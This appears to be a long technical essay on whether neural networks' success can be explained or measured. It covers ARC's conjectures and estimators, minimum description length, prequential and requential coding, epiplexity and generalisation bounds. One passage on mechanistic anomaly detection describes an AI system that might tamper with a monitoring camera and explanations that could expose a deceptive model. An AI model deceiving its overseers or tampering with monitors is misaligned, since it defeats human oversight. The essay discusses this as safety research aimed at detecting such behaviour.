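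The 99% makes the conjecture much weaker than a claim about proofs. If V could never accept a circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, that would mean that every unsolvable puzzle of a certain broad type has a short proof that it has no solution, which most computer scientists doubt. But ARC's V can accept some circuits without P. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern has about a 37% chance of having P. V has to accept all such circuits that have P, and the untouched bits may be the only structure available as evidence, so V will also accept some that don't. If V accepts a circuit, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, but the circuit may still lack it.

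An earlier version of the conjecture used ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. ARC abandoned it partly because V could succeed without advice by running the circuit on a few inputs. Another problem was that many kinds of random circuit nearly always give the same output, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is not surprising.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks that avoid this second problem. They showed that a wide network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function, the operation each neuron applies to its weighted sum, is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve. The common function that replaces negative numbers with zero fails this condition because its results are never negative, but subtracting about 0.4 from each result makes it meet the condition. They proposed such networks as a setting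 for the conjecture, which would bring the conjecture closer to the models people use, although those models have trained weights rather than random ones.

If the conjecture is true and extends to trained networks, even a network that no person can understand has a reason for its success that a machine could use. The conjecture does not provide a way to find that reason, and the reason could be a shortcut.

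If the conjecture is false, some circuits have extremely unlikely properties with no reason that fits in a manageable advice string, and so might some networks. ARC writes that it might then lose confidence that networks are explainable in its sense, and change its research direction. It also suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, although researchers might still find a V that appears to work.

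### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges its progress by comparison with sampling, which estimates a network's average output by running it on N random inputs and taking the mean. According to ARC's *matching sampling principle*, a mechanistic estimator can always do as well. Each network architecture should have an estimator, and each setting of its weights should have an explanation whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. Given that explanation, the estimator should, for any N, take about as long as N runs of the network and have an average squared error no larger than that of N samples.

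As stated so far, the principle could be met by an explanation that just contains the answer. ARC prevents this by requiring the estimator to answer questions chosen at random from a very large set. A stronger version also requires that an algorithm running alongside training can find the explanation, using compute at most proportional to that used for training.

To illustrate why it expects the principle to hold, ARC describes a circuit that reads 100 bits. A simple heuristic estimate is that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations by accident, for no further reason. The explanation then needs to include only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases.

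*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that an estimator can beat sampling for one class of networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic network in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. The networks in the paper have random weights and receive inputs drawn from a bell curve. The algorithm tracks *cumulants*, which are statistics of the activations, instead of running inputs through the network. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Starting from the exact cumulants of the inputs, the algorithm approximates those of each layer in turn until it reaches the average output.

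For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the computation the method needs grows more slowly with width than the computation sampling needs. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

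The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples would take, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of 1 in 569,500. Drawing 5,695 samples would miss such an event about 99% of the time.

Trained networks are harder because the method drops the higher-order cumulants, which are small in wide random networks but can become large with training. By late 2025 ARC had made substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights, but had not fully solved this case. Wu and colleagues still list trained networks as an open problem. They suggest treating the weights as partly structure that training selected and partly leftover randomness, but leave the details to future work.

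ARC has also launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests. Contestants try to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks with eight layers of 256 neurons. Eight layers is close to the depth at which ARC's method began to do worse than sampling. Even a large improvement would leave open how to find and use the structure that training creates.

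### What counts as a brute fact

Some of what a trained network does has no explanation inside the network. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, a series of critical posts that ARC recommends to readers, makes this a central objection. Its author, David Matolcsi, worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appear together in its training data. An explanation of the model can't include the history of American politics, so it has to accept this pattern as a given, or *empirical regularity*. But if researchers can treat anything they like as a given, they could do the same with the fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which would leave the behaviour they most need to understand unexplained.

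Matolcsi also describes a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But a search that rewarded such connections might exhaust its resources rediscovering physics that the model does not use, and never reach the parts of the model that could conceal deception. Matolcsi saw no good plan for directing the search to the right facts.

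In 2026 an ARC researcher who had recently returned to the organisation, almost certainly Paul Christiano, replied in the same discussion that ARC had changed its view. It had once expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, but it now thinks that everything in a purely computational system should have an explanation. For example, an estimator given the rules of chess and the players' programs should be able to work out how much losing a queen reduces a program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. Only facts about data from an unknown source would still be accepted without explanation.

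According to the reply, ARC would prefer the simplest of those facts that account for the model's performance. "'Obama' follows 'Barack'" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts would not assume it. The reply also drops the plan of choosing which facts about the model to explain. A single explanation, about as large as the model, would cover all the structure that training put there, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by spending more time on each question.

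This answers the "Barack Obama" objection in principle and makes ARC's position easier to test. If ARC's methods fail on chess, where the rules are fully specified, it cannot blame unexplained facts about the world. According to the reply, though, more work is still needed to separate what a model has learned about its data from the calculations it performs, and this is not ARC's main focus. Matolcsi answered that he no longer followed the work closely enough to debate it. He had thought the full plan very unlikely to succeed. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before much more capable AI makes its work obsolete.

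### Right for the right reasons

Suppose ARC's methods worked on the two pneumonia classifiers, the one that recognises the hospital and the imagined one that detects hundreds of faint signs of disease. An explanation of the first classifier's score would have to include the fact that pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. An analyst could replace this with the facts about another hospital and recalculate the expected score. The score should fall sharply for the first classifier but change little for the second, even though nobody had understood either classifier. Christiano hopes to use explanations this way to predict when a distribution shift will make a model less accurate.

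The analyst would still need to know what changes at the new hospital. If the faint signs are linked to pneumonia in New York but not in Indiana, analyzing the weights cannot reveal this, because it is a fact about patients. The method could show what a network's success depends on, but people would need other evidence that those conditions will still hold.

ARC also hopes to detect when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons on a particular input, which it calls *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Matolcsi gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault monitored by a camera. The explanation "It is competent, and its goal is for the camera to show a diamond" fits the camera image equally well whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the camera. A useful explanation would need more detail, but he knew of no rule for how much. ARC acknowledges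 in its 2026 overview that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

The estimator may also have to use the explanation without verifying it. If a training process tried many sets of weights and kept one whose average output was unusually high by chance, an algorithm that tracked the process could record this, but there might be no short proof of it. ARC therefore does not require the estimator to verify the explanation, and relies on the algorithm that produced it during training. A hospital that bought a finished classifier without a record of its training might have no trustworthy explanation.

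## Measuring how much a network has learned, in bits

Researchers can estimate how many bits it takes to describe what a network has learned from its data, even when they cannot explain the network. A network that has memorised coincidences in its data should need a longer description than one that has found a regularity, whether or not anyone can understand that regularity.

The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, recommends the model that minimises

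L(model) + L(data given model)

where L is a length in bits. Statisticians call a description of this form a *two-part code*. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, present it as a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the inputs, such as a set of X-rays, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob a model, followed by whatever he needs to correct its predictions. The sum resembles surprise accounting, but its first term describes the model itself, whereas surprise accounting describes the reasons the model works.

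Suppose there are 10,000 X-rays, each labelled yes or no. If the labels came from coin flips, Alice can do no better than sending them one by one, which takes 10,000 bits. She could send a model that has memorised all the labels, and Bob would need no corrections, but the model itself would take about 10,000 bits. Other codes don't help either, because very few random strings have a much shorter description.

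Now suppose that a rule 500 bits long predicts the labels with 1% errors. Encoding a label that matches the prediction takes log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, and encoding one that does not takes log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.64 bits. The 9,900 matches take 144 bits and the 100 errors take 664, which makes 808 bits for the labels. With the 500 bits for the rule, the total is about 1,308. A rule that made no errors but was 1,500 bits long would bring the total to 1,500, because it would add 1,000 bits to the rule and save only 808 on the labels. MDL therefore selects the shorter rule, despite its errors.

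### Why counting parameters fails

A network's parameter count is a poor measure of its complexity. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a network of 1,649,402 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The network classified all 50,000 training photographs correctly and 85.75% of new ones. The researchers then retrained it with the same settings on random labels. It again matched every training label, but it was right on only 9.78% of new photographs, which is no better than guessing.

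A larger network matched 95.20% of the random labels on about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks learned the real pattern and also memorised the random labels. They still fitted every label, but their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the proportion of random labels rose.

The two CIFAR-10 networks had the same number of parameters and the same perfect training score, but one had learned to recognise objects and the other had stored a list. A low parameter count can also be misleading. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter, α. For any number of suitably placed points, however they are labelled, some value of α makes the curve positive at exactly the points labelled "yes".

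Adding up the bits in the weights has the same fault. Sending 50,000 labels from ten equally likely classes takes 50,000 × log₂10, or about 166,000 bits. At the standard 32 bits per weight, sending Zhang and colleagues' network takes about 53 million bits, more than 300 times as many. By that measure, even the network that had learned to recognise objects would be a longer description of the labels than a plain list of them.

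### Rounding the weights

Developers often *quantise* a trained network, rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits. The best methods need about 4 bits per weight and reduce performance only slightly. This shortens the description, but its length is still proportional to the number of weights.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a network that has billions of parameters but trained on only a few examples. The network must have a short description, because anyone with the random seed, the training procedure and those examples could recreate it. Yet quantisation, which rounds the parameters, could not shrink it much without changing its outputs. Quantisation therefore gives large networks long descriptions even when they have learned very little.

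### Prequential coding

*Prequential* coding, short for "predictive sequential", transmits the labels without sending any weights. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure. Alice encodes the first batch of labels using her network's predictions, so a label the network gave probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Bob decodes the batch, and both train their networks on it. The networks stay identical, so Alice can use the improved predictions to encode the next batch. At the end, Bob has every label and can reproduce the trained network.

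The total is the area under the *loss curve*, which plots the average number of bits needed to encode each new example as training proceeds. If a network learns quickly, the curve drops early and the area under it is small.

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for the CIFAR-10 labels. The three networks in the table each classified about 93% of new photographs correctly.

| Code | Bits for the labels, including the network |
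|---|---|
| No network, all classes equally likely | 166,000 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | More than 428 million |
| Weights after compression | More than 14 million |
| Prequential | 45,300 |

With the prequential code, a network with millions of parameters can describe the labels in far fewer bits than a list would take. For random labels, no code averages less than 166,000 bits. Description length can therefore reveal from the training data alone that a network has fitted noise, which a training score of 100% cannot do. It does not by itself reveal shortcuts, because they also reduce the number of bits needed to send the labels.

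Blier and Ollivier also trained networks to minimise description length, using a *variational* code that stores each weight only as precisely as necessary. When handwritten digits were given random labels, the description length settled at the length achieved by guessing and the weights stored no information, so this kind of training did not memorise noise. It also learned less from real data. The best such code for CIFAR-10 was 89,000 bits long, and its network classified fewer than 70% of new photographs correctly.

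A prequential total combines the bits needed for the labels with the bits needed for the network. To separate them, researchers subtract the number of bits the labels would take under the final network, and call the difference the *regret*. Suppose a network guesses the first 500 of the 10,000 X-ray labels and then learns the 1%-error rule all at once. The first 500 labels take 500 bits and the other 9,500 take about 768, for a total of 1,268. The final network could encode all 10,000 in 808 bits, so the regret is 460 bits, close to the 500-bit length of the rule.

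Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of its trained weights. They measure that length with a code based on how often the training procedure produces each set of weights. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version, the correlation between regret and the gap between training and test performance exceeded 0.9.

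The theorem requires a nearly perfect fit to the training data. Language models trained on a single pass through a huge body of text don't fit it that well, so for them the subtraction is only a rule of thumb. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that both numbers are upper limits on the true lengths, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit on the true difference.

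Without the subtraction, the code gets longer as the data gets more random. If someone flipped 30% of the X-ray labels at random, each label would take about 0.88 bits to encode, even with a network that had learned the rule perfectly. A million such labels would take about 880,000 bits, although the rule would still be 500 bits long. Text has the same problem, because even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next.

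### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues' *requential* coding removes most of this cost. A network can usually learn the same thing from many different samples of the same kind of data, so the receiver does not need the exact examples. The method applies to *generative* models, which produce data such as text or images, and it uses two of them. The *teacher* usually trains on real data. The *student* is the model that the code describes, and it trains only on data that it has generated itself. Each step works as follows:

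1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
2. The sender uses the teacher to pick one candidate, by a rule that makes the picks follow the teacher's probabilities and not the student's.
3. The sender records the number of that candidate, such as 37.
4. The student trains on the candidate, which brings it closer to the teacher.

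The receiver starts with the same student and the same random numbers, regenerates candidate 37 and trains on it. After all the steps, the receiver has an exact copy of the final student without needing the teacher.

If the teacher gives an outcome x probability Q(x) and the student gives it P(x), the cost of a step is approximately the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

KL(teacher, student) = Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/P(x))

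For example, if the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂1.8 + 0.1 × log₂0.2, or about 0.53 bits. If both give it 0.5, the divergence is zero, although the answer itself would take a full bit to send. The code grows only when the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. Each message also has a small overhead, which is negligible for large batches.

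Sending a model this way would be extremely slow, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. But to measure the length, researchers only need to train both models and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training.

Qiu and colleagues tested requential coding on transformers with 100 million parameters, trained on two billion *tokens*, the units into which text or images are divided. It used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The requential code was shorter than the weights stored at 4 bits each, while the prequential code was longer than the unrounded 32-bit weights.

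Larger models had shorter descriptions. The number of bits needed to reach the smallest model's loss fell as the parameter count grew about a hundredfold. Averaging the predictions of several networks had a similar effect. An ensemble of eight networks with 77 million parameters each needed fewer bits to reach a given loss than one such network did. Larger models learn more from each example, and averaging cancels some of the random differences between networks. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra computation the receiver has to do. Even so, a network's size is poor evidence that it has memorised its data.

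The method's main limit is that it describes the student exactly, but not the teacher. Measuring an existing model requires training a student to imitate it. A student with nearly the same average loss could still behave differently on rare inputs, so its short description would not prove that the teacher was equally simple there. The description also never gets shorter, even if the student later forgets something it learned. As with any code, a long description may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one.

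### The local learning coefficient

Prequential and requential codes require running the training. A third approach, the *local learning coefficient* (λ), needs only the finished weights and some data. It measures how quickly the set of good weights around the trained ones shrinks as the definition of "good" becomes stricter.

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its error is w₁² + w₂². The settings with an error of at most ε fill a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so it takes one more bit to pick out a good setting. Suppose instead that the error is w₁², so w₂ has no effect. The good settings fill a strip of width 2√ε. Halving ε divides the width by √2, so it takes only half a bit more. The coefficient is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

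In general, picking out a good setting takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. If each of d weights matters independently, λ is d/2. In neural networks, λ is lower because many changes to the weights make little or no difference to the output. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved a corresponding result for two-part codes in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Under certain technical conditions, such a code can send n examples using about λ log n more bits than would be needed if the receiver already knew the true probabilities.

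The theory also suggests that a network with a larger coefficient needs more bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters at many points in training. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with larger estimated coefficients generally needed finer rounding. Over a large part of training, a straight line fitted to this relationship accounted for 98% of the variation.

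This agreement is some evidence that both methods measure something real about the network. But nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer. The estimates depend on settings the researcher chooses and, according to Urdshals and colleagues, probably differ from the true values. They are more useful for comparing versions of a model than for stating how many bits it has learned.

### Data that look random to one observer and structured to another

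How short a description can be also depends on how much computation the receiver can do. Finzi and colleagues build this into the two-part code by setting a time limit, T. Among all programs that run within the limit and assign probabilities to the data X, let P* be the one that minimises

length of the program + expected value of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this much computation can extract. The second term, calculated for P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that observer. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every outcome the same probability. An endless sequence of alternating zeros and ones has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy.

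Encryption is the clearest case in which observers disagree. A *pseudorandom generator* can stretch a secret key of 128 random bits into a billion bits. Anyone who has the key can describe the output in 128 bits plus the length of the generator. Without the key, an observer with unlimited time could try every possible key, but if the generator is secure, an observer with a realistic amount of time cannot distinguish the output from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues proved that for the time-limited observer, nearly all the bits count as randomness and almost none as structure.

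They also tested this on *cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three values, so eight bits specify the whole rule. The researchers trained language models to look at a row of 64 cells and predict it 48 steps later:

- With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, and little structure or randomness remained to measure.
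- With rule 30, they made no progress, so the data counted as almost entirely random.
- With rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the data contained both structure and randomness.

All three rules are equally short, and a program given the rule could compute the answer with 64 × 48 = 3,072 simple updates. Rule 30 looked random because these networks did not learn to carry out those updates. In practice, measured epiplexity therefore depends on the kind of network and the training method as well as the amount of computation. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) includes this dependence in its definition by describing the prequential total as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm.

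The order of the data can affect how much a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, giving either the moves first and the final position last, or the reverse. The second order is harder because the moves are much more difficult to recover from the position than the position is to work out from the moves. With enough computation, the data was more random to models trained in the harder order, but they also learned more structure from it. With little computation these differences disappeared, probably because the models had learned only surface patterns common to both orders.

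Researchers estimate epiplexity from either the regret of prequential coding or the length of a requential code. The regret is typically several times larger than the code length, but the two measures rank datasets similarly. When Qiu and colleagues compared datasets of five billion tokens each, models learned very little from random strings or simple repetition, more from images and the most from text.

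A radiologist and a network are also observers with different abilities. Hundreds of faint signs of pneumonia might look like noise to the radiologist, who cannot weigh them all together, while the network can use them to predict the label. People's failure to see a pattern in the data is therefore only weak evidence that the network's pattern is spurious. Epiplexity counts all the structure a model extracts, whether or not it is useful for a particular task, so a high value is not evidence that the pattern is sound.

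### The choice of coding language

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the more basic objection that whether a model is simple always depends on the language used to describe it. Any model has a short description in some languages and a long one in others. For example, a language could use a single symbol to stand for one particular list of 10,000 random labels.

Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever the data, because a program in one language can run in another if an interpreter comes with it. This change is negligible only when the data are large. If the interpreter takes 50,000 bits, the choice of language could reverse the comparison between 1,308 and 10,000 bits for the X-ray labels, but not a difference of a billion bits.

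Neural networks have no standard programming language, so a two-part code for a network depends on the choice of *prior*, which assigns a probability to each setting of the weights and so determines how many bits each setting takes. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) looked for less arbitrary priors. They call a two-part code *universal* if its shortest description of any dataset is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. Such a code must represent every computable model, using at most a constant more bits than the shortest program for that model.

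A real transformer has limited time and memory, so it cannot meet this condition exactly. Shaw and colleagues proved that families of codes for transformers can approach it as the number of layers and the length of the input grow. They constructed weights that make a transformer interpret a program supplied as extra tokens at the start of the input. The prior then penalizes the length of the program rather than the number of weights. The guarantee still includes an unknown constant, which could be large for any particular model and dataset. It also applies only to the shortest description, which training may not find.

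They tested a version of the code suited to ordinary training on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. A transformer they built by hand took about 870 bits to encode and was right on every test sequence, including ones longer than those in the training set. A transformer trained from random weights with the same objective took about 2.8 million bits, and was right on all the training sequences but only 60.4% of the longer ones. The handmade network was correctly ranked as far simpler under the code, but training did not find it or anything close to it.

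## What compression guarantees, and why the shortest description can be a shortcut

A model that has a short description and makes few errors on its training data will probably make few errors on new data from the same source. This theorem, often called the *Occam bound*, holds whether or not anyone understands the model.

### The Occam bound

A model's *true error* is the fraction of examples it would get wrong in an unlimited supply of new ones from the same source. Suppose someone picks a model before seeing any data and tests it on n independent examples. By *Hoeffding's inequality*, the chance that its error on those examples is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). For 10,000 examples and ε = 0.02, this bound is about 1 in 3,000.

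This doesn't apply directly to a trained model, because training selected the model for its low error on those same examples. Among millions of bad models, a few will do well by luck. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so we can keep the total chance of being misled below δ by dividing δ among all the models that training could have selected.

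A *prefix code* provides a way to divide it. In such a code no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends. For any prefix code, the sum of 2^(−L) over all the codewords is at most 1, where L is the length of a codeword in bits. A model with an L-bit description can therefore have the share δ × 2^(−L), and all the shares together come to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

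true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With a million training examples and δ = 0.05, a model of 8,000 bits has L ln 2 of about 5,545 and ln(1/δ) of about 3, so the gap is √(5,548/2,000,000), or about 5.3 percentage points. For a model of 8 million bits, the gap is 167 points, which guarantees nothing because no error rate exceeds 100%. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*.

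A list of a million yes-or-no labels takes a million bits, and a description that long allows a gap of up to 59 points between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. A model that only stores its labels therefore can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing. Even a model with a perfect training score needs a description shorter than about 0.72 bits per example to get that guarantee.

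The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Any code that meets this condition is valid, as Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, though one that suits the model badly makes the bound looser. Fixing the code in advance partly answers the objection that description length depends on the choice of language. A language can have a single symbol for a particular list of random labels, but only if someone chose that list before seeing the labels.

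If many settings of the weights work equally well, *PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can save some bits by not specifying one setting exactly. They replace the full length of one model's description with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of acceptable models and the prior.

### Bounds for real networks

Older theory measured the complexity of a whole family of models instead of the one that training found. The *VC dimension*, for instance, is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. Networks that can fit random labels, like those of Zhang and colleagues, score so high on these measures that the resulting bounds are vacuous. Zhang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which such large networks were simple. Wilson replies that compressed size is such a measure, and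 that the theory behind it is decades old.

Wilson also recounts that in 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a useful PAC-Bayes bound for a network trained on handwritten digits and a vacuous one for a network trained on digits with noisy labels. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues showed with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

Lotfi and colleagues later obtained bounds for language models, including versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA 2, by compressing them heavily. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that such a guarantee covers the compressed model and may reveal little about the original. Their method needs no compression. It divides the possible inputs into regions and uses the number of training examples in each. It gave useful bounds for all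 30 unaltered image classifiers they tested, which had up to 600 million parameters. For one classifier with a 20% error on validation images, the method guaranteed an error of at most 30%.

A prompt can also have a guarantee, because it is a short description of a change to a model's behaviour. If the code treats all tokens as equally likely, a 50-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 830 bits, and with 10,000 examples the guarantee limits the gap to 17 points. If the code gives shorter codewords to plausible English, the prompt might take 150 bits, and the limit would be about 7 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explores such better priors, which matter most when there are few examples.

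**Requential codes.** The strongest bounds for language models in pretraining come from Qiu and colleagues, whose requential code describes a student model by the choices a teacher makes among the student's own outputs. The tokens of a text are not independent, so the formula for language models differs from the one above. Let D be the number of training tokens, V the size of the vocabulary and C the description length per token, which is roughly L ln 2/D. The bound on the loss of a slightly smoothed version of the model is

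expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C

where Σ depends on how much the loss varies. The loss is in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the code takes one bit for every 100 tokens and there are 96 possible characters, C is about 0.007. The term with ln V then adds 0.03 nats and the one with √2 adds 0.12, with the Σ term still to come.

For models trained on two billion characters of web text, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the parameter count rose from 1.7 million to 247 million. Guessing at random among 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56. When the training data grew in proportion to the model, at 20 tokens per parameter, the gap between training loss and guaranteed loss narrowed to 0.26 nats for the largest of these models. The previous best bounds, from 2025, came from rounding each weight to 4 bits. Qiu and colleagues beat even an idealised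 version of that method in which rounding doesn't make the model worse.

Bits per parameter also fell steadily as models grew. If this trend continues, the guaranteed gap will shrink towards zero. But the guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher.

Developers now improve many language models with reinforcement learning, by having them attempt problems and rewarding answers that a program confirms are correct. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained the first useful bounds for this training at the scale of billions of parameters. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. Because the base model is fixed in advance, only the changes to it count towards the description.

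They first trained a teacher in the usual way, so that it could explore freely. They then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting far fewer numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five levels. The student's changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy.

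When Zhu and colleagues applied a standard training method directly to the same base model, the bounds were vacuous, because that method adjusts many more numbers. So a vacuous bound is poor evidence that a model has memorised its data. The useful bounds are valid only if the base model is independent of the training questions. If its developers had already trained it on some of them, the calculation would leave out part of what the model had learned from those questions.

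### What compression adds to a held-out test

A held-out test gives a tighter guarantee with much less effort. The model is fixed before it is tested on the held-out examples, so L is 0 in the Occam bound. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is √(3.0/20,000), or about 1.2 points. Matching this with a million training examples would require a model description shorter than about 430 bits.

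Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) concede this point about their own bound in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*. Their bound depends on how many features are ever active in a *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features. The bound needs about 50,000 evaluation samples to become useful. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the finished model would give a tighter result, but consider their bound worthwhile because it connects performance to the structure of the activations.

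Compression is more useful when data are scarce, because every example can go into training. It also accounts for choosing among models. If a team tries 1,000 models on the same 10,000 held-out examples and keeps the best, the gap grows from 1.2 to 2.2 points. Choosing one of 1,000 models takes about 10 bits, which the Occam bound includes. When many teams have reused a public test set for years, nobody may know how many bits to count. A bound calculated from the training data avoids this problem if it counts every model the team could have chosen.

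Compression can also help explain a test result. Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but its description grew so fast that the guarantee was strongest after about one pass through the data. They could therefore calculate from training alone that the model was starting to memorise, whereas a held-out test would show only that performance had stopped improving.

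Neither method gives a guarantee for data from another source. "Rank Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients" is a very short rule, so a bound of this kind would easily guarantee that it works on new patients from the same two hospitals, but it would still fail on patients in Indiana. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds do not hold when the type of data changes, unless labelled examples of the new type are available. If they are, and nobody used them to choose the model, the description-length term drops out and the bound is the same as for an ordinary held-out test. A hospital that wants a guarantee for its own patients therefore needs labelled X-rays from those patients, however well the model compresses.

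### When the shortest description is the right one

If a short program produced the labels, the shortest network that fits them will usually be right about new examples too. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, proved this for programs in a simple language with loops, comparisons and basic arithmetic. They showed how to turn any such program into a network whose weights are repetitive enough to have a short description. Few networks have short descriptions, so a wrong one is unlikely to match a large set of examples by chance.

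One example is deciding whether a number is prime. Suppose n numbers are picked at random between 1 and N, and each is labelled as prime or not. The shortest network that fits all the labels has an expected error of at most a constant times (ln N)/n. Only about one number in 20 up to a billion is prime, so a network that always answered "not prime" would be right about 95% of the time. But once n is much larger than (ln N)², the shortest network's expected error is small compared with the share of primes, so it must recognise most of them. If someone corrupts a fraction of the labels, the error is roughly proportional to that fraction, plus a term that shrinks as n grows.

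The theorem assumes we have the shortest network, which ordinary training may not find. It also assumes that a single program produced all the labels. Real data often contain several patterns that predict the label, and the shortest description may use the wrong one.

### The robustness window

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out which pattern a learner would use if it always chose the shortest description. They consider data from a mixture of *environments*, such as different hospitals, and compare three models:

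- The spurious model uses a simple cue whose link to the label varies between environments.
- The robust model uses only features whose link to the label is the same in every environment.
- The Bayes-optimal model uses everything, including clues to which environment an example came from. It predicts best on the training mixture but can fail in a new environment.

For N examples, the expected description length of each model, leaving out the randomness that no model could predict, is

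bits for the model + N × excess bits per example

The excess is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the amount of data. When data are scarce, a shorter model can therefore give the shortest total description even if it predicts poorly. With enough data, a longer model that predicts better gives a shorter total.

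Suppose the spurious, robust and Bayes-optimal models take 2,000, 10,000 and 60,000 bits, with excess costs of 0.25, 0.05 and 0 bits per example.

| Examples | Spurious | Robust | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 10,500 | 60,000 |
| 40,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| 200,000 | 52,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 252,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
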